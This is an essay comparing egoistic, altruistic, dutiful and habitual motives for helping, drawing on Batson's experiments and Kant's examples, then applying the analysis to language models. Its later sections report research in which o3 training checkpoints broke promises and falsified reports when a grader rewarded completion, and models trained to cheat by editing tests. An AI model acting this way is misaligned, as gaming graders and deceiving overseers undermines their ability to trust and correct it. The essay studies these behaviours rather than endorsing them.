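# Telling altruistic, dutiful and self-interested helping apart, in people and in language models

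## Four reasons to help

People help one another for different reasons, and the act often looks the same whatever the reason. Philosophers have argued about those reasons since Plato. Thomas Hobbes held that people give only to gain some good for themselves, while Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that people sometimes care about others for the others' sake. In the late twentieth century, psychologists, above all C. Daniel Batson at the University of Kansas, tested the question in a programme of experiments. Researchers have since begun to ask a similar question about why language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help users.

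A student spends her Saturday afternoons at a nursing home, talking with a resident who has no family nearby. She may want community service on her résumé. She may have grown fond of the resident and want him to be less lonely. She may believe that people with free time owe some of it to those who have nobody. Or she may go out of habit, because she has gone every Saturday since school, where her teachers praised her for it.

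Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002), in *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, sort motives by their ultimate goal, meaning what a person wants for its own sake. The ultimate goal of an egoistic motive is the helper's own benefit, which includes pay and praise but also escape from guilt, shame or the distress of watching someone suffer. An altruistic motive has another person's welfare as its ultimate goal. The goal of a duty motive, which Batson calls principlism, is to uphold a moral principle such as justice. The fourth motive is collectivism, whose ultimate goal is the welfare of a group.

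Habitual helping does not fit this scheme, because it has no goal. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) applies "altruistic" and "egoistic" only to goal-directed action, so helping automatically is neither, however much good it does. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) describes habitual helping as repeating actions that were rewarded in the past, whatever they bring now.

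For the student, the four explanations lead to different expectations about when the visits will stop:

| Reason for the visits | What she wants for its own sake | What should end them |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit | A better résumé | The résumé has its line |
| Concern | The resident's welfare | He finds better company |
| Duty | To do what the principle requires | She decides the principle does not apply to her |
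| Habit | Nothing in particular | A long run of visits that bring no reward |

### Ultimate and instrumental goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates a chain of desires with a cup of coffee. Someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, so they form a new desire to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce a further desire, and so on until the person moves a foot. Each desire produced this way is instrumental, meaning that the person has it only because satisfying it should help satisfy another. The chain has to start with an ultimate desire, which isn't instrumental, or it would run in a circle or go back forever.

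An ultimate goal is whatever a person is really after, and it need not be lofty or important. A bicycle path can be an ultimate goal for someone who simply wants to ride on it. For a business executive who campaigns for the same path to improve a public image, the path is an instrumental goal. The two campaigners may collect the same signatures, but Batson and colleagues expect the executive to lose interest if a cheaper way to improve the image turns up, because people bypass an instrumental goal once they have a better route to their ultimate goal, which they can't bypass in the same way.

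Actions also have unintended effects. The path may cut petrol consumption, though the cyclist never thought about it. This third category answers an old argument for egoism, which holds that a person who wants to help is pleased when the help succeeds, so the pleasure must have been the goal. Batson and Shaw reply that this confuses the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure with the claim that pleasure is always the goal. The first claim may well be true, and an altruist can accept it, since the pleasure may be a by-product of getting what one wanted for somebody else. The second restates universal egoism and needs evidence.

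### Other senses of "altruism"

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will have, and raises the fitness of others. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that this is very different from the psychological sense. A creature with no mind can be a biological altruist. Loving a child purely for the child's sake usually doesn't make a mother one, because caring for offspring tends to raise her own fitness.

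Economists and anthropologists often call an act altruistic if it is costly, benefits someone else and promises no foreseeable return, whatever the agent's motive. Economists also use the word more loosely for acts that come from a preference for improving others' welfare, even if that preference is itself a means to the agent's own pleasure. An experiment can therefore demonstrate altruism in an economist's sense without answering Batson's question, which is about the agent's ultimate goal. From here on, "altruism" has Batson's psychological sense.

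### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Batson rejects the simplest method, which is to ask people why they helped. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, a short account of his method, people often do not know their ultimate goals in a value-laden matter like helping, or will not reveal them. Observers cannot see goals either, so they have to infer them from behaviour, and a single act is not enough. If the student's visit both improves her résumé and helps the resident, an observer cannot tell from the visit alone which of the two she was after. Batson compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns.

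Batson and Shaw use a story about an office to show how to tell motives apart. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she has come to like him or wants him to take her to the weekend's concert. He can't tell from her behaviour that morning. After lunch, Suzie finds two concert tickets in her mail, a present from her father, and walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can conclude that she was after the concert, because she passed him over once she could go without him.

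An investigator first lists the goals that the act might serve, then changes the circumstances so that a person can reach one goal without the others. If the person still does the act when it is no longer the best way to reach a goal, the investigator rules that goal out. A teacher reasons the same way when a student stays interested in a subject after the grading ends. In Batson's best-known experiment, participants watched a student called Elaine who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Permission to stop watching gave them a way to relieve their own distress without helping her.

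The method works by elimination, so an investigator can rule out only the goals that somebody thought to list. The subject must also notice the change. If Suzie had not opened her mail, Frank could have learned nothing from her behaviour after lunch. And a goal that the investigator rules out may still have been part of the subject's motivation. Batson and Shaw accept that a person can have egoistic and altruistic motives at once, and that their strengths add up when both favour the same action. A student who would visit a resident for the sake of her résumé alone, or for the resident's sake alone, will keep visiting when either reason disappears. Her continued visits show that she did not need the reason that disappeared, but it may still have motivated her before then.

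### Why sacrifice proves so little

Even a very large sacrifice does not prove that the motive was altruistic. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, or a man who gives up his place in a rescue craft and dies, could still have acted for his own benefit. Batson and Shaw list several ways this could happen. Either man may have acted to escape the guilt he expected to feel if he let others die. He may have wanted admiration, or a reward in a life to come. He may have misjudged the danger and not expected to die. Some of the rewards of heroism also grow with the sacrifice, so a larger sacrifice does not necessarily outweigh the reward.

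None of this shows that the cynical reading is true. A single act of help is still consistent with more than one motive, however high the stakes. Altruism also doesn't require sacrifice. Someone who hugs a friend may give up nothing and still have the friend's comfort as their only ultimate goal. To tell motives apart, an investigator needs to compare situations, so observing a small favor under two different conditions can reveal more than observing a heroic act once.

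### When egoism drops out

Even if ideal experiments ruled out every egoistic explanation of a helpful act, they would not show that the act was altruistic. Butler noticed in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer, which is a desire for neither one's own benefit nor anyone else's welfare. Desires to preserve great works of art, to obey God or to do one's duty are similar. If people have any of these as ultimate desires, egoism is false, but altruism may still not exist.

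Duty is the most serious rival to altruism, because acting from duty and acting from concern often lead to the same act. Kant thought that only action from duty had true moral worth, and many later philosophers distrusted sympathy because it is fickle and partial. It is much less certain whether people act on duty as an ultimate goal. They may keep to a principle in order to think well of themselves or to avoid self-reproach, which would make the motive egoistic. Batson and colleagues add that the motive often seems weak in practice, because principles are abstract and people are good at finding reasons why a principle does not apply to them in a given case. Their examples include watching public television without contributing, and thinking it fair to put nuclear waste near other people's homes. As of 2011, Batson knew of no clear evidence that upholding a principle is ever an ultimate goal,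 and of none that rules it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from that admission that if nobody has properly tested the duty motive, it is premature to conclude that altruism exists, even if every egoistic alternative has failed. It adds that every culture has many norms, or rules about what one does and does not do, beyond the few principles that philosophers discuss. Some theorists argue that people have an ultimate desire to comply with these norms. A student who visits the nursing home because her family has always done that sort of thing might be acting on such a desire. Habit has not been ruled out either. This is a strong objection to the usual summary of Batson's work, which takes the failure of egoistic explanations to establish altruism, but it does not support egoism.

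### The dictator game

The dictator game is a standard task economists use to study generosity. The experimenter gives one player, called the dictator, a sum of money, and that player alone decides how much, if any, to pass to another participant. The recipient cannot refuse the split or retaliate, so a dictator who cares only about money should keep everything.

People who give money away in a dictator game care about something besides money, but their giving alone doesn't show what. They may want the recipient to be better off, want to divide the money fairly, or dislike looking greedy to the experimenter. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of many such experiments, and a later reanalysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann confirmed the findings with one important exception. Engel found no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give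 it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option reduces giving. Pure concern for the recipient does not readily explain that result, because the recipient's need is the same in both versions. A wish to avoid the meanest available choice explains it better, because giving nothing looks less bad when taking is possible.

### How a language model comes to help

A language model gains nothing from keeping ten dollars in a dictator game, so an investigator testing whether it helps for its own benefit first needs some idea of what could benefit it. The way developers make models suggests a few candidates.

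The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, which is made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The network predicts how each text continues, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people comfort, bargain, cheat and fear for their lives. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores come from human preferences, and others from automatic checks that a sum is correct or a program runs.

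The score a model gets from its grader is the obvious candidate for its self-interest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that developers don't modify it or so that it gains influence later. Those further aims are also candidates. A weaker candidate comes from pre-training. A model may talk of wanting to survive or get paid only because people write that way, without having anything at stake.

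A model shaped by rewards does not necessarily have reward as its goal. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. A model can likewise earn high scores without representing scores at all. It is then more like the student who sets out every Saturday without thinking than the one with the résumé. Training can also strengthen traits that nobody rewards. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common, and it became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation. Training could strengthen a helpful manner in the same way.

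We don't yet know when to expect training to produce reward-seeking and when to expect mere habits that happen to score well. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but the support comes from a toy mathematical model. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz consider a similar puzzle about people who acquired a desire for others' welfare because it brought them rewards. They still call the desire altruistic, though "non-classically" so, because it is a desire for others' welfare. By that standard, a history of rewards doesn't make a model an egoist, just as being praised by her parents for sharing doesn't make a child one.

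Motives matter in practice because they predict behaviour in situations no one has tested. Batson gives examples of volunteers. A student who wants a line on her résumé has it the first time she enters the building and may not return, and a father who organises a baseball team for his daughter's sake may drop it when she takes up tennis. Predicting behaviour can matter even more with models. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI note that good behaviour has to carry over beyond the tasks and domains of training, since people now use these systems in so many settings. Yet as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a model that serves the developers' intentions give the same answers. The two can behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when there is no grader.

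## Taking away the profit

When someone does the right thing and also profits from it, an investigator can take away the profit and see whether they still do it. Kant reasoned this way about imagined people in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) to isolate acts done from duty. Many right acts merely conform to duty, because the person does them for some other reason.

### Kant's four cases

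Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. Fairness requires this, but so does good business where there is plenty of trade. Kant sees no reason to think that the man treats his customers equally out of love for them, and concludes that he is honest only because it pays.

Kant never takes this shopkeeper's profit away, so he is assuming the motive. The philosopher J. David Velleman draws the comparison more fully in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*. One of his shopkeepers gives correct change to attract customers, while another would rather cheat them and refrains solely because cheating is wrong. On an ordinary day the two behave alike. An observer could test a real shopkeeper's motive by watching him serve a traveller who cannot count the local coins and will never come back. If the shopkeeper knows he could get away with cheating,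 giving the traveller correct change would count against profit as the explanation.

In the other three cases Kant does remove a motive. He considers preserving one's own life a duty, but nearly everyone also wants to live. So he imagines a man whose misfortunes have destroyed his desire to live. The man wishes for death but still keeps himself alive. Since neither love of life nor fear motivates him, Kant attributes his conduct to duty.

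Kant's next character is a philanthropist who enjoys spreading happiness and has no vanity or selfish purpose. Then his own grief extinguishes his sympathy for others. He still has the means to help, and he does so because he ought to. Kant says this is the first time his help has moral worth.

The philanthropist's grief removed an altruistic motive if he had wanted other people's welfare for its own sake, but an egoistic one if he had wanted the pleasure of helping. Kant's description supports both readings, because he rules out self-interest but also says that such people delight in the contentment of others so far as it is their own work. Someone who wanted only that others be content would be just as pleased if a neighbour had helped them.

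The last case concerns a man with gout. Kant thinks that people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, because they are tempted to do wrong when they are miserable. Usually they do so anyway, because they want to be happy. But the man with gout may prefer the food and drink in front of him to the uncertain benefits of health, and decide to put up with the pain. His general desire for happiness then no longer moves him, so if he still looks after his health, Kant says, he does so from duty. This is an unusual example of duty because the man himself benefits, and it shows that an observer can't infer a motive from who benefits.

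Kant remarks that duty is easy to tell from self-interest when a person has no direct inclination to the act, meaning no desire to do it for its own sake. He finds it much harder to tell duty from a direct inclination. The shopkeeper's profit is a consequence of fair dealing, and a change of customers can separate the two. The sympathetic philanthropist wants to do what duty requires, so no change in prices or customers will separate his sympathy from his duty. An observer would have to change the man himself, as grief does in Kant's story.

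Even then, the philanthropist might keep giving for other reasons, such as pride in his reputation or a habit of giving at Christmas. Kant can exclude these motives by describing a man who lacks them, but an experimenter has to find a way to exclude each one.

### Moral worth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains why Kant credits only acts done from duty with moral worth. A person who acts only for the sake of happiness does their duty only as long as the two happen to coincide. Kant thinks the same of sympathy, which may lead someone to comfort a friend but may also lead them to help the friend cheat in an exam.

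Kant says that sympathetic help deserves "praise and encouragement but not esteem". Velleman compares esteem to the way parents value each of their children as special, without ranking them. On this reading, Kant does not rank acts done from duty alone above those a person also wants to do, and it would be no improvement if people disliked doing their duty. The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the opposite reading by advising people to cultivate hatred of their friends, so that friendly acts towards them would be virtuous.

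Moral worth is also different from rightness. The philosopher Richard McCarty (2015) points out in *Duty and Moral Worth* that a wrong action can still have moral worth if the agent did it because they mistook it for a duty. So evidence that someone helped from duty would not show that the help was any good.

### When either motive would be enough

Most helpers probably have more mixed motives than Kant's characters. Suppose a man gives to charity out of sympathy and because he thinks he ought to, and either motive alone would have been enough. Richard Henson took up such cases in 1979, and his approach allows the gift to have moral worth as long as duty alone would have been sufficient.

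Removing a motive is a way to check that condition. Consider four men who all give while they have both motives:

| What it takes for him to give | If his sympathy disappears | If his sense of duty disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Either motive | He still gives | He still gives |
| Duty | He still gives | He stops |
| Sympathy | He stops | He still gives |
| Both motives together | He stops | He stops |

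In Kant's story, grief removes only the man's sympathy. If he still gives, and no other motive is at work, duty is enough to make him give. But the observer doesn't know whether sympathy would have been enough too. Removing duty but not sympathy on another occasion would answer that question. As with the student's visits, neither removal shows which motive produced the original gift.

McCarty describes a deeper difficulty with the word "sufficient". If the man's sense of duty was present and strong enough to produce the gift, it is hard to explain why it did not. If it did, then he acted from duty, and the proposal no longer explains how an act from sympathy can have moral worth.

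Barbara Herman suggested that motives can work on two levels. Sympathy prompts the man's gift, while duty serves as a check that would stop him if the gift were wrong. He might give happily until he learned that the money belonged to somebody else. Paul Benson objected in 1987 that if it is good to have feelings among the motives that prompt an act, it is good for the same reason to have them among those that regulate it. McCarty rejects the two-level picture because he thinks that motives compete to prompt actions and do not regulate one another.

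The dispute affects which experiment to run. If duty works as Herman suggests, taking away a man's sympathy is a poor way to test for duty. A better test would leave his sympathy in place and put him in a situation where it inclines him to do something wrong.

### The hospital visit

Duty sometimes seems the worse motive. In 1976, Michael Stocker gave the example of a person who visits a friend in hospital solely because it is the right thing to do. The friend has company whatever the motive, but may well feel let down on learning it, because most people hope their friends visit out of care for them.

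Kant's defenders reply that he never asked people to visit their friends without affection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take the motive of duty to be a standing commitment to treat the fact that something is a duty as a sufficient reason to do it. A good person can have this commitment along with warm feelings, and can even cultivate those feelings. McCarty adds that an act of kindness can be admirable without having moral worth in Kant's special sense. Kantian ethics requires people to do their duty, not to aim for moral worth in everything they do.

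The reply deals with the charge that Kant disapproved of affection, but it doesn't solve the problem with Stocker's visitor. The patient wanted the visitor to care about him for his own sake, which is different from having a commitment to doing right, however firm.

### Hidden motives

Later in the *Groundwork*, Kant says experience can never show with complete certainty that someone acted purely from duty. Even if a person examines their own mind as closely as possible and finds nothing but duty that could have moved them, a hidden impulse of self-love may still have been the real cause. Kant adds that people like to credit themselves with noble motives, and that moral worth depends on inner principles nobody sees.

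This limits every version of the method. Giving a passing traveller the correct change is evidence against the hope of repeat custom, but not against a wish to feel superior to the dishonest shop next door, or any other motive the observer has not thought of. Later experiments that hide a choice from everyone else have the same limit, because the person choosing still knows what they did.

However, Kant only doubted that we can be certain of someone's motive in a single case. We can still say that one motive is a more likely explanation than another, or that people in general help less when they no longer profit from it. We also learn more from taking away the profit when the good behaviour stops than when it continues. A shopkeeper who cheats as soon as it is safe has shown that his honesty depended on the risk of getting caught, whatever he believes about himself.

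### Setting the grader against users and developers

For a language model, the nearest thing to the shopkeeper's profit is a high score from its grader, which usually wants what users and developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, separated the two by training models to believe that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted the opposite. They did not remove the reward.

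They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Another model wrote thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts. The researchers then trained two copies of the model under study on these documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks and users who preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers counted the quotation marks.

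The measure is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers single and users prefer double) − (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers double and users prefer single)

A positive gap means the grader influences the model more than users do, and a negative gap means the reverse. A gap near zero may mean that both influence it equally or that neither does. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

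The researchers described these preferences in documents rather than in the model's instructions because a model would probably not believe an instruction saying that OpenAI's leadership insisted on double quotation marks. A capable model might also suspect a test and do what it thought the testers wanted, a problem discussed under evaluation awareness in a later section. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model complying, because the model being studied might have copied that behaviour.

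Changing a model's beliefs about one party at a time did not work. A model that wants to please users might learn that the grader likes single quotation marks, guess that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents in which European law required a certain style, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style. Teaching the model that the two parties have opposite preferences prevents that inference.

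To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training did move it towards users. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing versions of a model than to judging one version alone.

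### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each version, they trained 36 copies, covering every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

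The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise. It was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks, one of real programming exercises and one that combined coding with moral dilemmas. The researchers do not know why, but these tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the invented documents less often while doing them.

The researchers also tested honesty, using a task in which a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and can then finish its programming job only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the roles.

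| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the roles multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In a second task, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference was also small early in training and large late in training.

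The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that a belief corrupted it. The large change came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty, which made the model keep its promise in 91% of runs, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Like the shopkeeper's fair prices, these kept promises would have made the model seem honest to an observer who saw nothing else.

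The early version's results are harder to interpret. Both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

Højmark and colleagues did not rely on what the models wrote about their reasons. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in some transcripts a model took such actions without mentioning the grader. A search of the written reasoning alone would have missed those cases, much as Kant feared that people miss their own motives.

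### How far the result extends

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues correctly expected these models to be more sensitive to the grader's wishes. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way to cheat.

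The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training nevertheless comes from a single run of a single model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, which would mean that this kind of training does not always produce one, or the method may be at fault. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that with a new model it is hard to tell an absence of reward-seeking from a poor set-up. They also used mostly short, simple tasks and did not check broadly whether training on the documents had changed the models in other ways.

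There are theoretical reasons to expect results to differ between training runs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler model, explains why. A trick that solves one kind of task may be useless on the next, but practice at working out what a grader wants can carry over. With enough kinds of task, that general skill can overtake the separate tricks even if the model rarely uses it at first. The argument assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as the tricks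 do.

If the prediction is right, a reward-seeking model will be hard to correct in the usual way. Developers who find that a model has learned the wrong goal usually add training tasks on which that goal earns a low score. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well on those tasks too, so training on them won't correct its goal.

### What siding with users would show

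Suppose a model does the opposite of the late o3 version. It uses double quotation marks when users want them and the grader doesn't, and it stops using them when those preferences are reversed. The grader's approval then can't explain its choice, just as the hope of repeat business can't explain why a shopkeeper gives correct change to a traveller who is passing through. The model may still give the grader's preferences some weight, but it gives users' wishes more.

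This conclusion depends on whether the model's beliefs really changed. When Højmark and colleagues presented the conflict to models openly, some recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that choice, so its motive was still reward even though its answer favoured users.

Seeking grader approval is also only one form a model's self-interest could take. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training can favour equally. A model that ignores the grader's preferences about quotation marks might still have another of these motivations.

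Even without any self-interested motive, a model could help for different reasons. It might care about users and give them what they want because it is good for them, or it might follow a rule that it should do what users want, whether or not it is good for them. Either model would write double quotation marks when users prefer them, so the gap would be the same. Kant found this comparison hard because the inclination and the duty call for the same act. A model could also act this way out of habit, if training had simply made it conform to whatever it had read about users' preferences.

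Højmark and colleagues did not set out to separate care from rule-following, and they did not include a set of principles among their competing parties. They mention that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does. Separating care from a rule of serving users would require a request for which care and the rule would lead to different responses, such as one that would harm the user who makes it.

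## Offering an easy way out

A person who sees someone suffer may become upset and help in order to feel better. Changing the customers or prices won't remove this internal benefit, but an experimenter can offer an easier way to get it by letting the person leave. Leaving may relieve the person's own distress, but it does nothing for the one who is suffering.

Batson and Shaw work out which actions would satisfy each goal that a helper might have:

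| What the helper wants | Helping | Someone else helps | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from their own distress | Works if the suffering ends | Works if the suffering ends | Works |
| Praise, or pride in having helped | Works, and trying may be enough | Does not work | Does not work |
| Freedom from guilt and blame | Works, and trying may be enough | Works | Works only with a good excuse |
| The other person's welfare | Works if the suffering ends | Works if the suffering ends | Does not work |

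Letting people leave separates those who help to relieve their own distress from those who help out of concern for the other person. Having a third party help separates those who want credit from those who are concerned. Neither change separates duty from concern. Almost no principle that requires people to help would excuse them because they had walked away, so someone acting from duty should stay and help, as should someone acting from concern.

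### Elaine's shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* In it, 44 women each watched another student, Elaine, attempt a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The women thought they were seeing her over closed-circuit television, but they were watching a scripted videotape, and Elaine was working with the researchers. The experimenter had told each woman to form an impression of how Elaine performed under unpleasant conditions.

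Elaine clearly found the shocks hard to bear. After the second trial she told Martha, the assistant giving them, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive even to mild shocks. Martha wondered aloud whether the participant, who was watching, might take Elaine's place. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would.

Half of the women had to watch only two trials, which were now over, so a woman who refused could leave. The other half had to watch all ten, so refusing meant sitting through eight more trials of Elaine's shocks.

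The researchers also tried to vary how much empathy the women felt for Elaine. Before the shocks began, each participant read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. The researchers knew the participant's own answers from a screening session some weeks earlier, and made Elaine's either very similar or very different. People tend to feel more empathy for someone like themselves. The next section discusses how reliably an experimenter can raise empathy.

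The two changes together made four groups of eleven. These are the women who agreed to trade places:

| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape (two trials to watch) | 2 of 11 (.18) | 10 of 11 (.91) |
| Difficult escape (all ten trials) | 7 of 11 (.64) | 9 of 11 (.82) |

The effect of making escape difficult is the bottom figure in a column minus the top one:

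different Elaine: 7/11 − 2/11 = 5/11, or about 45 percentage points

similar Elaine: 9/11 − 10/11 = −1/11, or about −9 percentage points

difference between the two effects: 5/11 − (−1/11) = 6/11, or about 55 percentage points

So whether a woman could leave mattered a great deal when Elaine seemed different from her, and hardly at all when Elaine seemed similar.

### Why it takes all four groups

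Of 11 women who could have gone home, 10 chose to take the shocks instead. If people who feel empathy help only to relieve their own distress, most of these women should have left. But this result alone proves little, because the women may not have understood that they could leave, or the videotape may not have upset anyone enough to make leaving attractive.

The results for women who were shown an Elaine with none of their interests rule out both possibilities. These women watched the same tape, and 7 of 11 took Elaine's shocks when the alternative was to go on watching her. Only 2 of 11 did when they had the same permission to leave, so the exit was real and people wanted to use it. Dislike of this Elaine alone would not explain the low number, because most of the women helped her when they would otherwise have had to keep watching.

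Batson's hypothesis predicts low helping in one group and high helping in the other three, and the results matched. Only 2 of 11 women helped when escape was easy and Elaine seemed different, compared with 26 of 33 in the other groups combined. A theory that everyone helps for relief predicts that easy escape reduces helping whether Elaine seems similar or different.

As with the student's visits to the nursing home, the women who saw a similar Elaine may still have wanted relief, even though they didn't need that motive to help. Ten of the eleven helped when they could leave, so making escape difficult could have added at most one more helper.

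The groups were also very small. If ease of escape made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 2 against 7 about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. A rough 95% interval for the 55-point difference runs from 8 points to about 100. One experiment of this size would be a weak basis for a theory of human motivation, so it matters a good deal whether later experiments found the same pattern.

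### Pills, lecture notes and stronger shocks

Similarity might have changed more than empathy, by making the women like Elaine or count her as one of their own group. In their second experiment, the researchers changed how participants interpreted their own feelings instead of changing Elaine's questionnaire. Each woman took a placebo pill before watching the tape. The researchers told some women that the drug would make them feel warm and sensitive, and told the others that it would make them uneasy. Watching Elaine tends to produce both feelings. A woman who attributed her warmth to the pill would therefore see distress as her response to Elaine, while a woman who attributed her uneasiness to the pill would see her response as sympathy.

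As before, easy escape reduced helping among women who took their response to be distress, but not among those who took it to be sympathy. However, 19% of participants became suspicious of the story. A woman who suspects a trick may volunteer because she doesn't believe there will be any shocks, or because she has guessed that the researchers are testing whether she is kind. Excluding these women does not fully solve the problem, because those who remain may no longer be comparable across the four groups.

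Miho Toi and Batson used a gentler situation in 1982. Students heard about Carol, a classmate who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go over lecture notes with her. In the difficult-escape condition, Carol was about to return to the student's own class, so a student who refused would keep seeing her. In the easy-escape condition, she would be studying at home. Here too, the students who felt most for Carol helped at a high rate even when they would not have to see her. According to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments built on the same logic have produced consistent results. Together they are better evidence than any one experiment, though most came from a single research group and its students.

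In a 1983 study that reversed the pattern, Batson, O'Quin and colleagues told participants that anyone who took the victim's place would get the strongest of four levels of shock, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy helped less when they could leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is compatible with altruism, because a person can want another's welfare for its own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain.

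Batson's group designed the study to produce the reversal, so the reply wasn't an excuse they thought of afterwards. But a wish to avoid pain explains only why fewer people helped, not why those who had to keep watching helped more than those who could leave. The most likely reason is that many of those who accepted strong shocks did so partly to end their own distress. So concern for the victim seems to have been real but limited, and once helping became painful enough, whether people helped depended on how much they wanted relief.

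The timing of the exit matters too. Elaine's observers could leave only after they had seen her suffer, but outside the laboratory people often leave earlier. In-Mind describes caseworkers, nurses of dying patients and pedestrians passing a homeless person who may try not to feel empathy because they know what it would move them to do. Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd found support for this idea in 1994. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a homeless person is acting for their own benefit, but they do it because they expect to care.

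### Leaving without forgetting

A person can leave a room and keep thinking about what happened in it. Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein both raised this serious difficulty in 1991. Suppose that women who felt little for Elaine expected to forget her once they left, while women who felt a lot expected to keep thinking about her. The second group could then get relief only by trading places with her. A purely egoistic theory would therefore predict what Batson found, which was low helping in one group and high helping in the other three.

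The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of the reader's own mother. Few people believe they could walk away from her in grave distress and feel fine afterwards. It is less obvious that anyone would expect to stay troubled by a stranger on a television screen who shared their interests, but the experiments had not tested this.

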